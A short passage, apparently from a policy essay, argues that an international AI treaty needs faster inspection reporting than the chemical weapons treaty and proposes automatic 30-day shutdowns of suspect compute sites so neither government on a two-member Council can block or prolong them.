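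An AI agreement would also need faster reporting than the chemical treaty, which allows 30 days for the final report. The small example site could complete another forbidden training run in that time. It would be better to act on the preliminary report, which the chemical team must deliver within 72 hours. If AI inspectors reported unexplained accelerators or a refusal to open a room at that stage, the agreement could require the machines to stay switched off until the Council had judged the case.

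If a shutdown needed the approval of both members of a two-member Council to begin, the accused government could block it. If it needed both members' approval to end, the accuser could keep an innocent site closed indefinitely. A shutdown that started automatically and expired after a fixed period, say 30 days, would give neither government that power, although an innocent operator could lose a month's business.
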